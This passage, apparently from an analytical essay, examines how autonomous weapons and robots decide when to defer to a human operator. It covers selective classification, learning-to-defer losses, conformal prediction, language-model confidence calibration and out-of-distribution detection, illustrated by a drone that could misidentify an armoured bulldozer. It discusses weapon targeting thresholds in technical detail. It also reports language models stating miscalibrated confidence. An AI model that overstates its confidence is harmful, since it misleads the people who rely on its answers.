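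The standard definitions come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A selective classifier has two parts. The function f labels each case x, and the function g equals 1 if the system keeps the case and 0 if it refers it. Then

coverage = E[g(x)]

risk = E[loss(f(x), y) × g(x)] / coverage

Here E is the average over all cases, y is the true label, and the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Risk is therefore the error rate on the cases the system decides itself. Neither figure includes the operator's mistakes on referred cases, so a weapon can have a low risk score even if its operator approves the wrong strikes.

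A risk-coverage curve plots the system's error rate on the cases it decides (risk) against the share of cases it decides (coverage) as the confidence threshold changes. At full coverage, the risk is the system's ordinary error rate. As the threshold rises, the system refers its least confident cases first, so both coverage and risk should fall. The curve falls steeply near full coverage if the confidence score is useful, but stays flat if the score is worthless, because the system is then referring cases at random.

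Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a classifier that was 93.5 per cent accurate. They chose a target error rate, used half of a held-out set of photographs to find the threshold, and measured the result on the other half.

| Target error | Measured error on kept cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
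| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |

Each reduction in coverage catches fewer errors per referral than the one before. Going from full coverage to 96 per cent means referring about 400 photographs in every 10,000, nearly half of which the classifier would have got wrong. The last step, from 84.7 to 78.6 per cent, refers about 610 more, but the classifier would have got only about one in eleven of those wrong, so the rest are needless deferrals. Under Chow's rule, a designer should stop when the share of errors among the next cases referred has fallen to d/c. When c/d is 1,000, that means continuing until 999 out of every 1,000 new questions are needless. An army that holds the moral view behind that ratio must be willing to provide enough people to answer them.

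A system that ranked its answers better by confidence would refer fewer correct ones to a human. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares real classifiers with a perfect-ordering bound, which is the performance of a system whose confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. With perfect ordering, the CIFAR-10 classifier could have reached zero error by referring only the 6.5 per cent of photographs it got wrong. It actually referred 21 per cent and still made some mistakes. The paper notes that even the strongest formal guarantees give practitioners little guidance on closing this gap with a finite model and finite data.

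Geifman and El-Yaniv do offer another kind of guarantee. Their procedure searches for a threshold and calculates an upper limit on the true error, allowing for bad luck in the sample. In these tests, the chance of the true error exceeding that limit was at most one in 1,000. On ImageNet, a much harder collection, they could guarantee a 2 per cent error rate at almost 60 per cent coverage, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the system's top five guesses. That measure is too lenient for a weapon, which must act on a single answer. When only the first guess counted, the error at 60 per cent coverage was about 10 per cent. All of these guarantees assume that future images come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold, so they no longer apply when the drone moves from a district of tanks to a district of buses.

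El-Yaniv and Wiener study the far end of the curve, where the system makes no errors. Their strategy keeps every rule consistent with the training data and refers any case on which those rules disagree, which is close to the remedy alignment researchers sought for inductive ambiguity. They prove that it never errs if the true rule is among the candidates and the data contain no noise, and that no other error-free strategy has higher coverage. If the list of candidate rules is finite, the share of cases it refers is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of training data. With infinitely many candidates, there is no general guarantee. They construct a case in which any system that must never err has to refer everything, even though each rule just draws a straight line between two categories. Results are much better when the data are favorable, but a designer who wants certainty on a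 battlefield can't assume they will be.

### Whose errors the threshold removes

Deferring more often can lower a system's average error rate while raising it for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets where a misleading cue often accompanies the right answer. One dataset used chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors usually treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

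As the systems referred more cases, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst-served group benefited much less. On a set of sentence pairs, halving the share of cases the system answered itself raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent and the next-worst group's from 77 to 95, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. On the X-rays and two other datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system referred more cases, and in that group the system was more likely to be wrong the more confident it was.

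Jones and colleagues prove that, for confidence scores with a fairly regular, symmetrical spread, raising the threshold for answering improves accuracy on a group if the system is right on more than half of that group's cases when it answers every case, and reduces accuracy if it is right on fewer than half. A system that has learned the wrong cue is most confident where that cue is strongest, and a higher threshold removes its hesitant answers first, including the ones it would have got right.

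The villagers' bulldozer could easily belong to such a group. If the drone has learned to look for tracks and steel plate instead of a gun, its most confident mistakes will be about the most heavily plated civilian vehicles. Raising the threshold can't make the drone attack more of these vehicles, because it only removes attacks. But it may prevent very few of the attacks on them, even as the average error falls. One overall curve would not show this, so testers need a separate curve for each kind of civilian vehicle they can think of.

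The same study found a partial remedy, which is to train classifiers to minimise the error on the worst-performing group instead of the average error. Higher thresholds then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires someone to label the groups during training, so developers can't apply it to groups they don't know exist.

### Learning to defer

Everything so far assumes that the human always answers correctly and that asking carries a fixed penalty, d. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argue in *Predict Responsibly* that a system should also consider how good the human is at the particular case. Their example is a program that looks for melanoma and does badly on the kinds that lack pigment. A doubt threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient would be better off with the program's uncertain answer. The program should also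 refer cases it is fairly sure about if the doctor is especially good at them.

They call this *learning to defer*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the loss that such a system tries to minimise:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

The classifier h gives a label, and the rejector r equals 0 if the system keeps the case and 1 if the system refers it to the human. The human's answer is m and the true label is y. Each expression 1{...} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The loss counts the system's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the human's mistakes on the cases it refers. The best policy is to refer a case whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the system's best guess.

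A charge for asking fits in easily. If q is the probability that the human is right on this case, and c and d are the same costs as before, the system should act when

p > q − d/c

Setting q to 1 gives Chow's rule, so the threshold of 0.999 applies only if the operator never makes a mistake. Madras and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary rejection is the special case of deferral in which the human's expected loss is the same for every example.

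With an operator who is right nine times in ten, the threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.899, so a worse operator gives the drone more freedom to attack without asking. This makes sense for a melanoma program, since Madras and colleagues assume that someone must eventually decide every case. For a weapon it would be a disaster, because the formula leaves out the option of breaking off. If that option is included, with the earlier costs of 1,000 for a wrongful strike, 20 for a lost target and 1 for a question, and the operator correctly identifies nine in ten vehicles, whether military or civilian, asking has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 0.86 and 0.997. With a perfect operator, the lower limit was 0.05. The operator's fallibility therefore hardly changes when the drone should attack by itself, but it greatly widens the range in which the drone should leave.

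### Training the rejector, and what it assumes

The loss above is too hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag give the classifier an extra output for "defer" and train it with a smoother loss. This loss rewards the system for choosing the right label and, on examples the human got right, also for deferring. They prove that minimising it leads to the best policy, provided the system can represent that policy and has enough data.

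In one experiment, researchers tested a new deferral method on the CIFAR-10 photographs, simulating the human by sampling from labels that crowd workers had given. The simulated human was right 95.2 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which trains separate models of the classifier's and the human's confidence and compares them, reached 95.1 per cent, no better than sending every photograph to the human. The new method reached 96.3 per cent, but it referred 48 per cent of the photographs to the human, where the simpler method referred about 21 per cent. The experiment applied no penalty for referring a photograph. For a drone with a busy operator, the extra 1.2 points of accuracy might not justify more than twice as many interruptions.

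A system that defers to a good human can still perform badly. Mozannar and Sontag also tested a filter for hate speech and offensive language, and measured the gap between its false alarm rate on tweets in African-American English and its rate on other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated human reviewer. When the simpler method chose which tweets to refer to the reviewer, the gap for the combined system was 0.45.

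The method depends heavily on how it models the human. Madras and colleagues treat the person as a fixed black box, and all the decision-makers in their experiments were simulated. In one test, which used a program that predicts reoffending, they reversed 30 per cent of the simulated human's answers about younger defendants. The system correctly learned to refer more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. But the simulated human's error rate was constant, while a real person's may change with tiredness or because the system sends only the hard cases. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) still defines the expert as a fixed predictor, with a penalty for consulting it.

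Newer work is relaxing some of these assumptions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses learning while the system is running and the available experts vary. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) builds on studies that include methods for training with missing human labels, controlling each expert's workload, and resisting inputs altered by an adversary. All of these problems would arise in a control room full of drone operators.

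The system still needs a record of operators judging similar vehicles to learn when an operator is more likely than the software to be right. An army can collect this record for tanks and buses on a training range. There are no operator records or training images for the plated bulldozer, so the system has to guess both p and q from vehicles that only resemble it. An operator who grew up on a farm might recognise the machine at once, but the rejector could not predict that.

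## How does a system measure its own uncertainty?

Chow's rule compares a threshold with p, the probability that the system's answer is right. A drone can't observe p, so it computes a substitute from its images, its software or its maps. Engineers hope this substitute will change when an answer is likely to be wrong. They can choose from several, which differ in the resources they require and the kind of doubt they detect.

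### The top class probability

The signal that takes the least computation is the classifier's highest score. A neural network first computes a raw score for each category, which can be any number. The softmax formula then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total of all the results, which gives positive scores that add up to 1.

Suppose the drone's classifier has only three categories, and the camera picks up the villagers' plated bulldozer, which belongs to none of them.

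| Category | Raw score | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured carrier | 6 | 403.4 | 0.980 |
| Lorry | 2 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| Bus | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the drone attacks. The 0.98 means only that the bulldozer resembles an armoured carrier far more than it resembles a lorry or a bus, which is true. Softmax also discards how well the vehicle matches any of the classes. A real armoured carrier with raw scores of 12, 8 and 6 would get the same three probabilities as the bulldozer, because only the differences between raw scores matter.

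Engineers could add a fourth category, "other". They would have to choose training pictures to represent everything else in the world, and an armour-plated bulldozer may still look more like an armoured carrier than like anything in those pictures.

A model's top probability is still a better signal than this example suggests. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) measured how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher top probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A worthless signal would score 50 per cent and a perfect one 100. The score on the CIFAR-10 photographs was 93 per cent, although the wrong answers had an average top probability of 80 per cent. The probabilities were useful for ranking answers, but not as literal estimates of the chance that an answer was right.

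Hendrycks and Gimpel ran the same test on unfamiliar inputs. The top probability separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of unrelated scenes 95 per cent of the time. For a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, it separated those articles from weblogs only 61 per cent of the time, and it averaged 93 per cent on the weblogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training text. The bulldozer is also unusually close to an armoured carrier, so this is the more worrying of the two results. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91 per cent, so even inputs very unlike the training data don't always get a low score.

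The top probability requires no extra computation, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls it a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass". It works best when the evidence is ambiguous, such as when a half-hidden vehicle gets similar scores for two categories.

### Disagreement among models

Engineers can train several classifiers, called an ensemble, on the same pictures from different random starting points, run each new image through all of them, and measure how far their answers differ. Five classifiers take about five times as much computation to train and run as one, which matters on a small drone with a small battery.

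An ensemble can separate the two kinds of doubt that a single score mixes. Suppose all five classifiers give a vehicle half hidden in dust a probability of 0.58 for "armoured carrier". Their scores match because the evidence is ambiguous, so the doubt is aleatoric. For the bulldozer, three give 0.9 and two give 0.1. The average is again 0.58, but this doubt is epistemic, because the training data did not settle the answer and the classifiers generalised from it differently.

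But the classifiers learned from the same pictures, so all five may have learned to look for tracks and steel plate instead of a gun. They would then agree on the same wrong label for the bulldozer.

Models in an ensemble can also disagree when nothing is wrong. There are many good ways to pick up a cup, so the models may propose different movements that would all succeed. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, compared ways of deciding when a robot arm should ask a human to take over. On a task that involved inserting a block into a hole, a trigger based on ensemble disagreement put the human in control for 26 per cent of the steps. Their method, which checks whether any of the robot's proposed movements would complete the task, needed human input for 5 per cent, counting a spoken question as one step. Harmless disagreement is less of a problem for a target classifier,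 where at most one label is right.

### Distance from the training data

Before a network produces its scores, it converts the image into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Images that the network treats as similar have similar lists. Engineers can store the lists for the training images and measure how far a new image lies from its nearest neighbours. The drone runs its classifier once and then searches the store, so this method needs less computation than an ensemble but takes memory to hold the lists.

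What the distance means depends on which examples the system stores. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, showed people videos of a robot's behaviour and had them flag the unsafe parts. Their system warns when the robot gets close to situations like the flagged ones, and it could detect when a quadcopter was about to miss a gate. *VLAConf* (2026) instead uses successful demonstrations and scores how well they support the robot's current situation. A vehicle that nobody has seen before resembles neither the recorded failures nor the recorded successes, so only a system that compares against successes would flag it.

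Distance directly targets epistemic uncertainty, which the top probability measures badly. Its weakness is that the network learned its representation to tell tanks from lorries. If that task did not require detecting whether a vehicle had a gun, the representation may barely record the gun, and the bulldozer's representation will be close to those of the armoured carriers.

### Disagreement between sensors

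A weapon may search for heat, electromagnetic, acoustic or visual signatures, as Trumbull's Lieber Institute article explains. A drone with more than one sensor can classify the target separately using each one's data and refer the decision to a human when the labels differ. The extra hardware adds weight and cost to a weapon that destroys itself on its first attack.

Disagreement between sensors is a good sign of failures and tricks that affect only one of them. An inflatable decoy can have the outline of a tank but no hot engine, and dust can spoil a camera picture without hiding the noise of the tracks. But a real tank parked with a cold engine would also make the sensors disagree. The bulldozer, with its large diesel engine, tracks and steel plate, could look, sound and give off heat like an armoured carrier. The sensors would then agree on the wrong answer, even though their measurements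 were independent.

### Explicit rules

To apply a rule such as "no armed attack near a protected site", the drone calculates the distance from the target to each site on a list and compares it with a limit. This doesn't measure the software's uncertainty. Trumbull's 500-foot margin around schools is a ban, but a designer could instead require the drone to ask a human about any target inside the margin, however high the score is.

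Checking the list takes negligible computation, but people must compile it and keep it current. A clinic that moved into a farmhouse last week won't be on it. The rule also depends on the drone knowing where it is, which an enemy can prevent by sending false navigation signals. Rules also catch only the doubts that somebody anticipated, which did not include plated bulldozers.

A system that refers a case whenever any of its signals fires can make many more needless deferrals than one that relies on a single signal. If five independent signals each fire for 5 per cent of ordinary tanks, at least one will fire for about 23 per cent of them.

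### Conformal prediction

None of these signals comes with a threshold whose error rate is known in advance, but a statistical method called conformal prediction can be used to choose one. It produces a list of plausible labels instead of a single label, and a human decides when the list leaves the answer unclear. The following example uses the three-category classifier and a target of 90 per cent.

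1. Engineers collect 99 pictures of vehicles whose true categories they know. This is the *calibration set*, and the classifier must not have trained on it.
2. For each picture, they take the probability that the classifier gave to the true category and subtract it from 1. A lorry that got 0.30 for "lorry" has a result of 0.70. A high result means that the classifier did badly.
3. They sort the results from lowest to highest and take the 90th, which is 90 per cent of 99 + 1. Suppose it is 0.60.
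4. For each new vehicle, the software lists every category with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

A vehicle with probabilities of 0.52, 0.45 and 0.03 gets two labels on its list, so the drone asks the operator. A vehicle with probabilities of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28 gets none, and the drone should ask about that one too. The drone acts by itself only when the list has exactly one label.

It is easy to forget that the list can be empty. A more accurate classifier gets lower results in the third step, which raises the cut-off. Once the cut-off is above 0.5, no two labels can both reach it, so every doubtful case produces an empty list. A drone programmed to ask only when it has several labels would then never ask. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026), a study of robots that follow directions through buildings, replaces an empty list with the robot's top choice. A weapon using the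 same rule would attack on the basis of its top choice despite being uncertain.

The list is guaranteed to contain the true category at least 90 per cent of the time if the new vehicle is *exchangeable* with the calibration vehicles, which means roughly that it comes from the same source and the order of the 100 vehicles doesn't matter. Its result is then equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls in the lowest 90 is at least 90 per cent. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate, although a bad classifier produces longer lists and more questions.

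The guarantee covers all vehicles together, so the error rate can be higher among the ones the drone attacks. Out of 1,000 vehicles, the list may omit the correct category for 100. If the drone attacks 400 of the 1,000 and all 100 omissions are among them, a quarter of its decisions to attack are wrong and the guarantee still holds. Stricter guarantees also need more data. To guarantee at most one omission in 1,000, engineers need at least 999 calibration vehicles. With fewer, the method lists every category every time.

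The guarantee doesn't apply to the bulldozer. No list could include the correct label, because "bulldozer" isn't one of the system's categories. The system assigns 0.98 to "armoured carrier", so the list contains only that label and the drone attacks.

Exchangeability is hard to maintain outside a laboratory. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that a robot's successive measurements are correlated, and that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings shift the data away from the calibration set. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) adds that the assumption fails if an adversary chooses the test cases after seeing the calibration set. Its analysis excludes such adversaries, although an army has to account for them.

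Engineers can partly correct for this. If they know how much more common buses are in the new district, they can give the buses in the calibration data more weight. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a robot that tests during operation whether new results still match the calibration data. If they don't, the robot adjusts its safety margin using feedback instead. This suits a robot that predicts where a pedestrian will walk, because it sees a second later whether it was right, but a drone that dives into its target gets no such feedback.

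### Robots that ask for help

The best-known test of using conformal prediction to decide when to ask a human comes from household robotics. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system built around a large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In one example, a robot must "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

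KnowNo first has the language model write four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers this multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it assigns to the five letters are the scores. KnowNo keeps only the options that pass a conformal cut-off, calibrated on 400 example scenarios. The robot acts if one option is left, but if there are more, it shows them to a human, who picks one or stops the robot.

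Tasks with several steps need a different calculation. A method that is right 90 per cent of the time at each step would get through ten steps only 35 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration sequence by the lowest score that the model assigned to a correct action at any step. It sets the cut-off from these scores, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

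In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, but the model had been told only some of them. The target was 75 per cent success. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options, most probable first, until their combined probability passes a limit. The researchers tuned that limit to match KnowNo's planning success and ran 50 trials with each method.

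| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came close to its target and asked for help less often than Simple Set, but it needed a human in 92 per cent of trials to complete three-quarters of them. The researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so this rate isn't typical, but it is relevant to an army attracted to doubt protocols because they need little radio contact.

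In an office kitchen, where the robot picked up objects and sometimes put them in the right bin or drawer, KnowNo asked for help in 67 per cent of cases and Simple Set in 81 per cent. About 87 per cent of the plans were right, but the robot completed only about 76 per cent of the tasks. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it plans, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the human always answers faithfully. The assumption about the scene did not hold when the drone had difficulty on the farm road.

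When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, an older language model that was biased towards options D and E, planning success stayed at 87 per cent but the help rate rose to 86 per cent. Conformal prediction should behave this way, because it can compensate for a poor model only by asking for help more often.

### What later work changed

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports an extreme example of this problem, using a small language model that performed tasks on a simulated grid, such as picking up a yellow ball. The model was so often confident in the wrong action that the conformal list had to include all six possible actions at every step to meet a 95 per cent target, so a human made every decision. Ordinary training on the task cut the help rate to 12.7 per cent. Training that also penalised long lists cut it to 9.7 per cent without reducing success.

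With the improved model, raising the target from 85 to 96 per cent also increased the help rate from 1 to 13.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues then tried the model on grids with different objects, and it stayed above its target in 80 test missions. That is encouraging, but only the objects and the layout had changed, and the missions were of the same four types.

Yuan and colleagues remove KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. Their system samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model choose the outcome that fits the instruction or answer "none of the above". If several outcomes remain on the conformal list, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over. On a drone, this would distinguish uncertainty about whether a vehicle is a carrier or a lorry from having no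 label for it, and the operator would need to respond differently in each case.

Asking these questions raised the robot's success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points. With 20 trials per condition, that is three extra successes, so the result is suggestive at best. In the same study, the vision-language model was overconfident before calibration, and prompting it to reason step by step could raise its question rate to nearly 100 per cent.

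Feliren and colleagues tested the standard method, which ignores the link between steps by treating every step of every route as a separate calibration case. It missed its target in most settings. Using the worst step of each route, much as KnowNo does, fixed this when the test routes came from the same pool as the calibration routes. But in buildings missing from the calibration set, the share of routes with the right action on the list at every step fell below the target.

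*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for asking by running whole tasks and counting how many succeed. Task success also seems the right measure for a weapon, since a commander cares whether the drone destroyed the correct vehicle rather than whether each intermediate label was on a list. Measuring it requires running enough complete attacks, real or simulated, to count the failures.

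### Confidence in language and vision-language models

KnowNo reads the probabilities that a language model assigns to each option's letter. Some companies don't let their customers see these probabilities. Yuan and colleagues checked the robot's options with Gemini 2.0 Flash, rather than the newer Gemini model they had for other work, because the older model made the probabilities available. A designer who can't see them can ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, or ask it the same question many times and check whether the answers agree.

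A model can state its confidence with almost no extra computation, since it only has to write one more number. But that number is generated text, and nothing forces it to match the chance of being right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions from documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82 per cent of the time, so it was wrong roughly nine times as often as its confidence implied. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had a stated confidence between 90 and 100, which makes it hard to set a threshold that separates the answers it should defer to a human from the rest.

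The gap between a system's confidence and its success rate can be much larger on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to settle. Its average estimate was 62 per cent, but its success rate was 10 per cent. Some of this gap arises because choosing the problems with the highest estimates also picks out overestimates. A deferral rule has the same effect, because the system acts on the cases where its confidence is highest.

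How well stated confidence matches accuracy varies widely between models and tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 questions and scored their stated confidence. Two did better than the human tester, several did worse than a baseline that answers at random with suitably low confidence, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. On a much narrower task, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence either carried no information about whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Recalibration can correct a model that always reports 98% confidence when 82% would be accurate, but it can't help if the reported number is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

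The study links the problem to training, citing research which found that models trained to imitate examples tend towards calibrated confidence, while models trained to maximise a reward become overconfident. Companies use reward training to make models more capable, so a more capable model's confidence may not be more trustworthy.

A model's internal probabilities may also indicate its errors better than the confidence it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. The spread of a model's probability over possible next words separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better, and measuring it takes only one run.

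A model that interprets pictures can misperceive a picture or reason badly about it. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to state a separate confidence for its perception and its reasoning, then combines the two so that the lower number counts more. A model with 0.9 for reasoning and 0.3 for perception gets 0.45 overall. This would be useful for the bulldozer if the 0.3 were based on the picture.

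*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) casts doubt on whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it has written about an image. The experiment varied the model's written description of the image and its written reasoning, then measured how much the stated confidence changed. Confidence in the visual stage barely changed in 64 to 73 per cent of cases in the base model, and in 70 to 79 per cent after calibration training. The training had improved the average match between confidence and accuracy, but it had not tied the stated confidence to what the model wrote about the particular image.

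Asking a model simply whether it is certain doesn't avoid the problem. In *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025), a robot had to recognise rooms from descriptions. When prompted to say whether it was certain, the model asked for help every time. When it instead listed the plausible answers itself, it asked for help in 15 per cent of cases but succeeded in only 19 per cent, compared with 12 per cent with no help at all. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), by contrast, robot-control models often went ahead when they should not have. The paper tested them on 1,250 images with instructions that were ambiguous, impossible or didn't match the scene.

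A system can measure its uncertainty by putting the same question to the model repeatedly, say, 20 times with some randomness in its output, and using the share of the most common answer as a confidence score. A variant of this method rewords the instruction each time. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), combining a robot model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction consistently reduced its calibration error.

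Generating twenty answers takes 20 times the computing of generating one, but using fewer answers can make a system ask for human help more often. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions in everyday language into formal logic for robots, estimates confidence from repeated answers and then applies a conformal cut-off. With targets of 95, 97 and 99 per cent, its translations were right 95.3, 97 and 98.2 per cent of the time. Halving the number of answers from ten to five raised the share of instructions that needed human help from 30 to 58 per cent.

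Asking a model the same question repeatedly can show uncertainty only if its answers vary. Ren and colleagues tried 20 differently worded prompts as an alternative to KnowNo's scores and found scenarios in which none of the 20 produced the correct option. Lowering the threshold could not add that option to the list. If a model gives the same wrong answer all 20 times, its answers agree perfectly, so the system acts without asking anyone.

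## Do uncertainty signals work in conditions the system has never met?

Engineers can tune an uncertainty signal only on examples they have. They have no pictures of the plated bulldozer, so whether the trigger fires for it depends on how the signal behaves outside those examples. In years of tests, mostly on everyday photographs, the signals have detected unfamiliar inputs fairly well when they look nothing like the training data but badly when they resemble it, as the bulldozer does.

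### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) contains one of the best-known early results, a proof about a very common type of neural network in which each unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, each category's raw score is a linear function of the input.

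Now take almost any input and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the gaps between the raw scores grow steadily with α. Suppose there are two categories and the gap between them is 0.5α. The softmax confidence in the leading category is then

1 / (1 + e^(−0.5α))

which is 0.62 when α is 1, 0.92 when it is 5 and 0.993 when it is 10. Confidence approaches certainty as the input moves further from anything in the training data. Engineers can't prevent this by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common way to recalibrate a classifier, because that only delays it.

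The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, but a camera's pixels have a maximum brightness, so Hein and colleagues also tested ordinary pictures. A classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs gave its top category an average probability of 0.95 on new photographs of the same kinds of object. The average was 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its categories, and 0.83 on random noise. With a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar photographs, the classifier also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers. A weapon that used this threshold to decide when to defer to a human would have wrongly failed to defer in those cases.

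Hein and colleagues then trained the classifier to have low confidence on noise, including noise they had altered to provoke high confidence. The share of house numbers it accepted fell from 78 to 12 per cent, and its accuracy on familiar photographs didn't fall. But on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs of other kinds of object, the share it accepted barely changed, from 71.5 to 71.1 per cent. Training on noise lowered the classifier's confidence on pictures with an unfamiliar structure but had almost no effect on ordinary photographs of unfamiliar objects.

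*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category whose score dominates as an input moves away from the training data, and proves that this stops confidence in the original categories from growing without limit. This fixes a real defect, but the bulldozer isn't far from the training data in this sense, because the drone's software places it among the armoured carriers.

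### Calibration when the weather changes

A drone will often see familiar vehicles through fog or a dirty lens. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, imitated such conditions by damaging test photographs in 16 ways, including blur, each at five levels of severity. They then measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, in percentage points. A quarter of the damaged test sets had errors at least as large as those in the last column.

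| Method | Median calibration error | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 13 | 29 |
| Recalibrated on familiar photographs | 5 | 18 |
| Ensemble of ten classifiers | 4 | 11 |

At the median, recalibration does nearly as well as an ensemble. When the damage is severe, it does much worse than an ensemble, though still better than the ordinary classifier. On a set of advertising data, recalibrated predictions were worse than the original ones under changed conditions. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that good calibration on familiar test data doesn't usually carry over to changed conditions. An army that certifies a drone's confidence scores on a clear day has therefore learned little about how reliable they are in smoke.

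Ensembles did best in most of these tests, and five models gave most of the benefit of ten. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the original under moderate or severe damage, so the ensembles' improvement didn't come from size alone.

Ensembles did much worse when the inputs belonged to new categories. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 per cent of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right, when at least 90 per cent should have been. The result depends on how many new bacteria were in the mixture.

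### What the benchmarks hold out

The measurements above are from 2018 and 2019. Since then, researchers have published well over a hundred papers on detecting novel inputs. Many used incompatible tests, and some researchers tuned their methods on the same novel inputs they later used to score them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on one set of tests with stricter rules.

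Their largest test uses classifiers trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The familiar images are 45,000 photographs from those categories, and the novel ones come from other categories. The "near" novel images include 49,000 photographs from 980 other categories of a larger ImageNet collection, plus 5,879 that researchers picked by hand. The "far" ones include surface textures and photographs from a wildlife collection. For this test, Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections by how difficult they were for detectors, so the gap between near and far scores partly results from that sorting, though its size is still informative.

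The score, called AUROC, works like the one Hendrycks and Gimpel used. It is the percentage chance that the detector rates a random novel image as more novel than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50.

| Method | Near novelties | Far novelties |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| ASH with varied training images | 82.2 | 96.1 |

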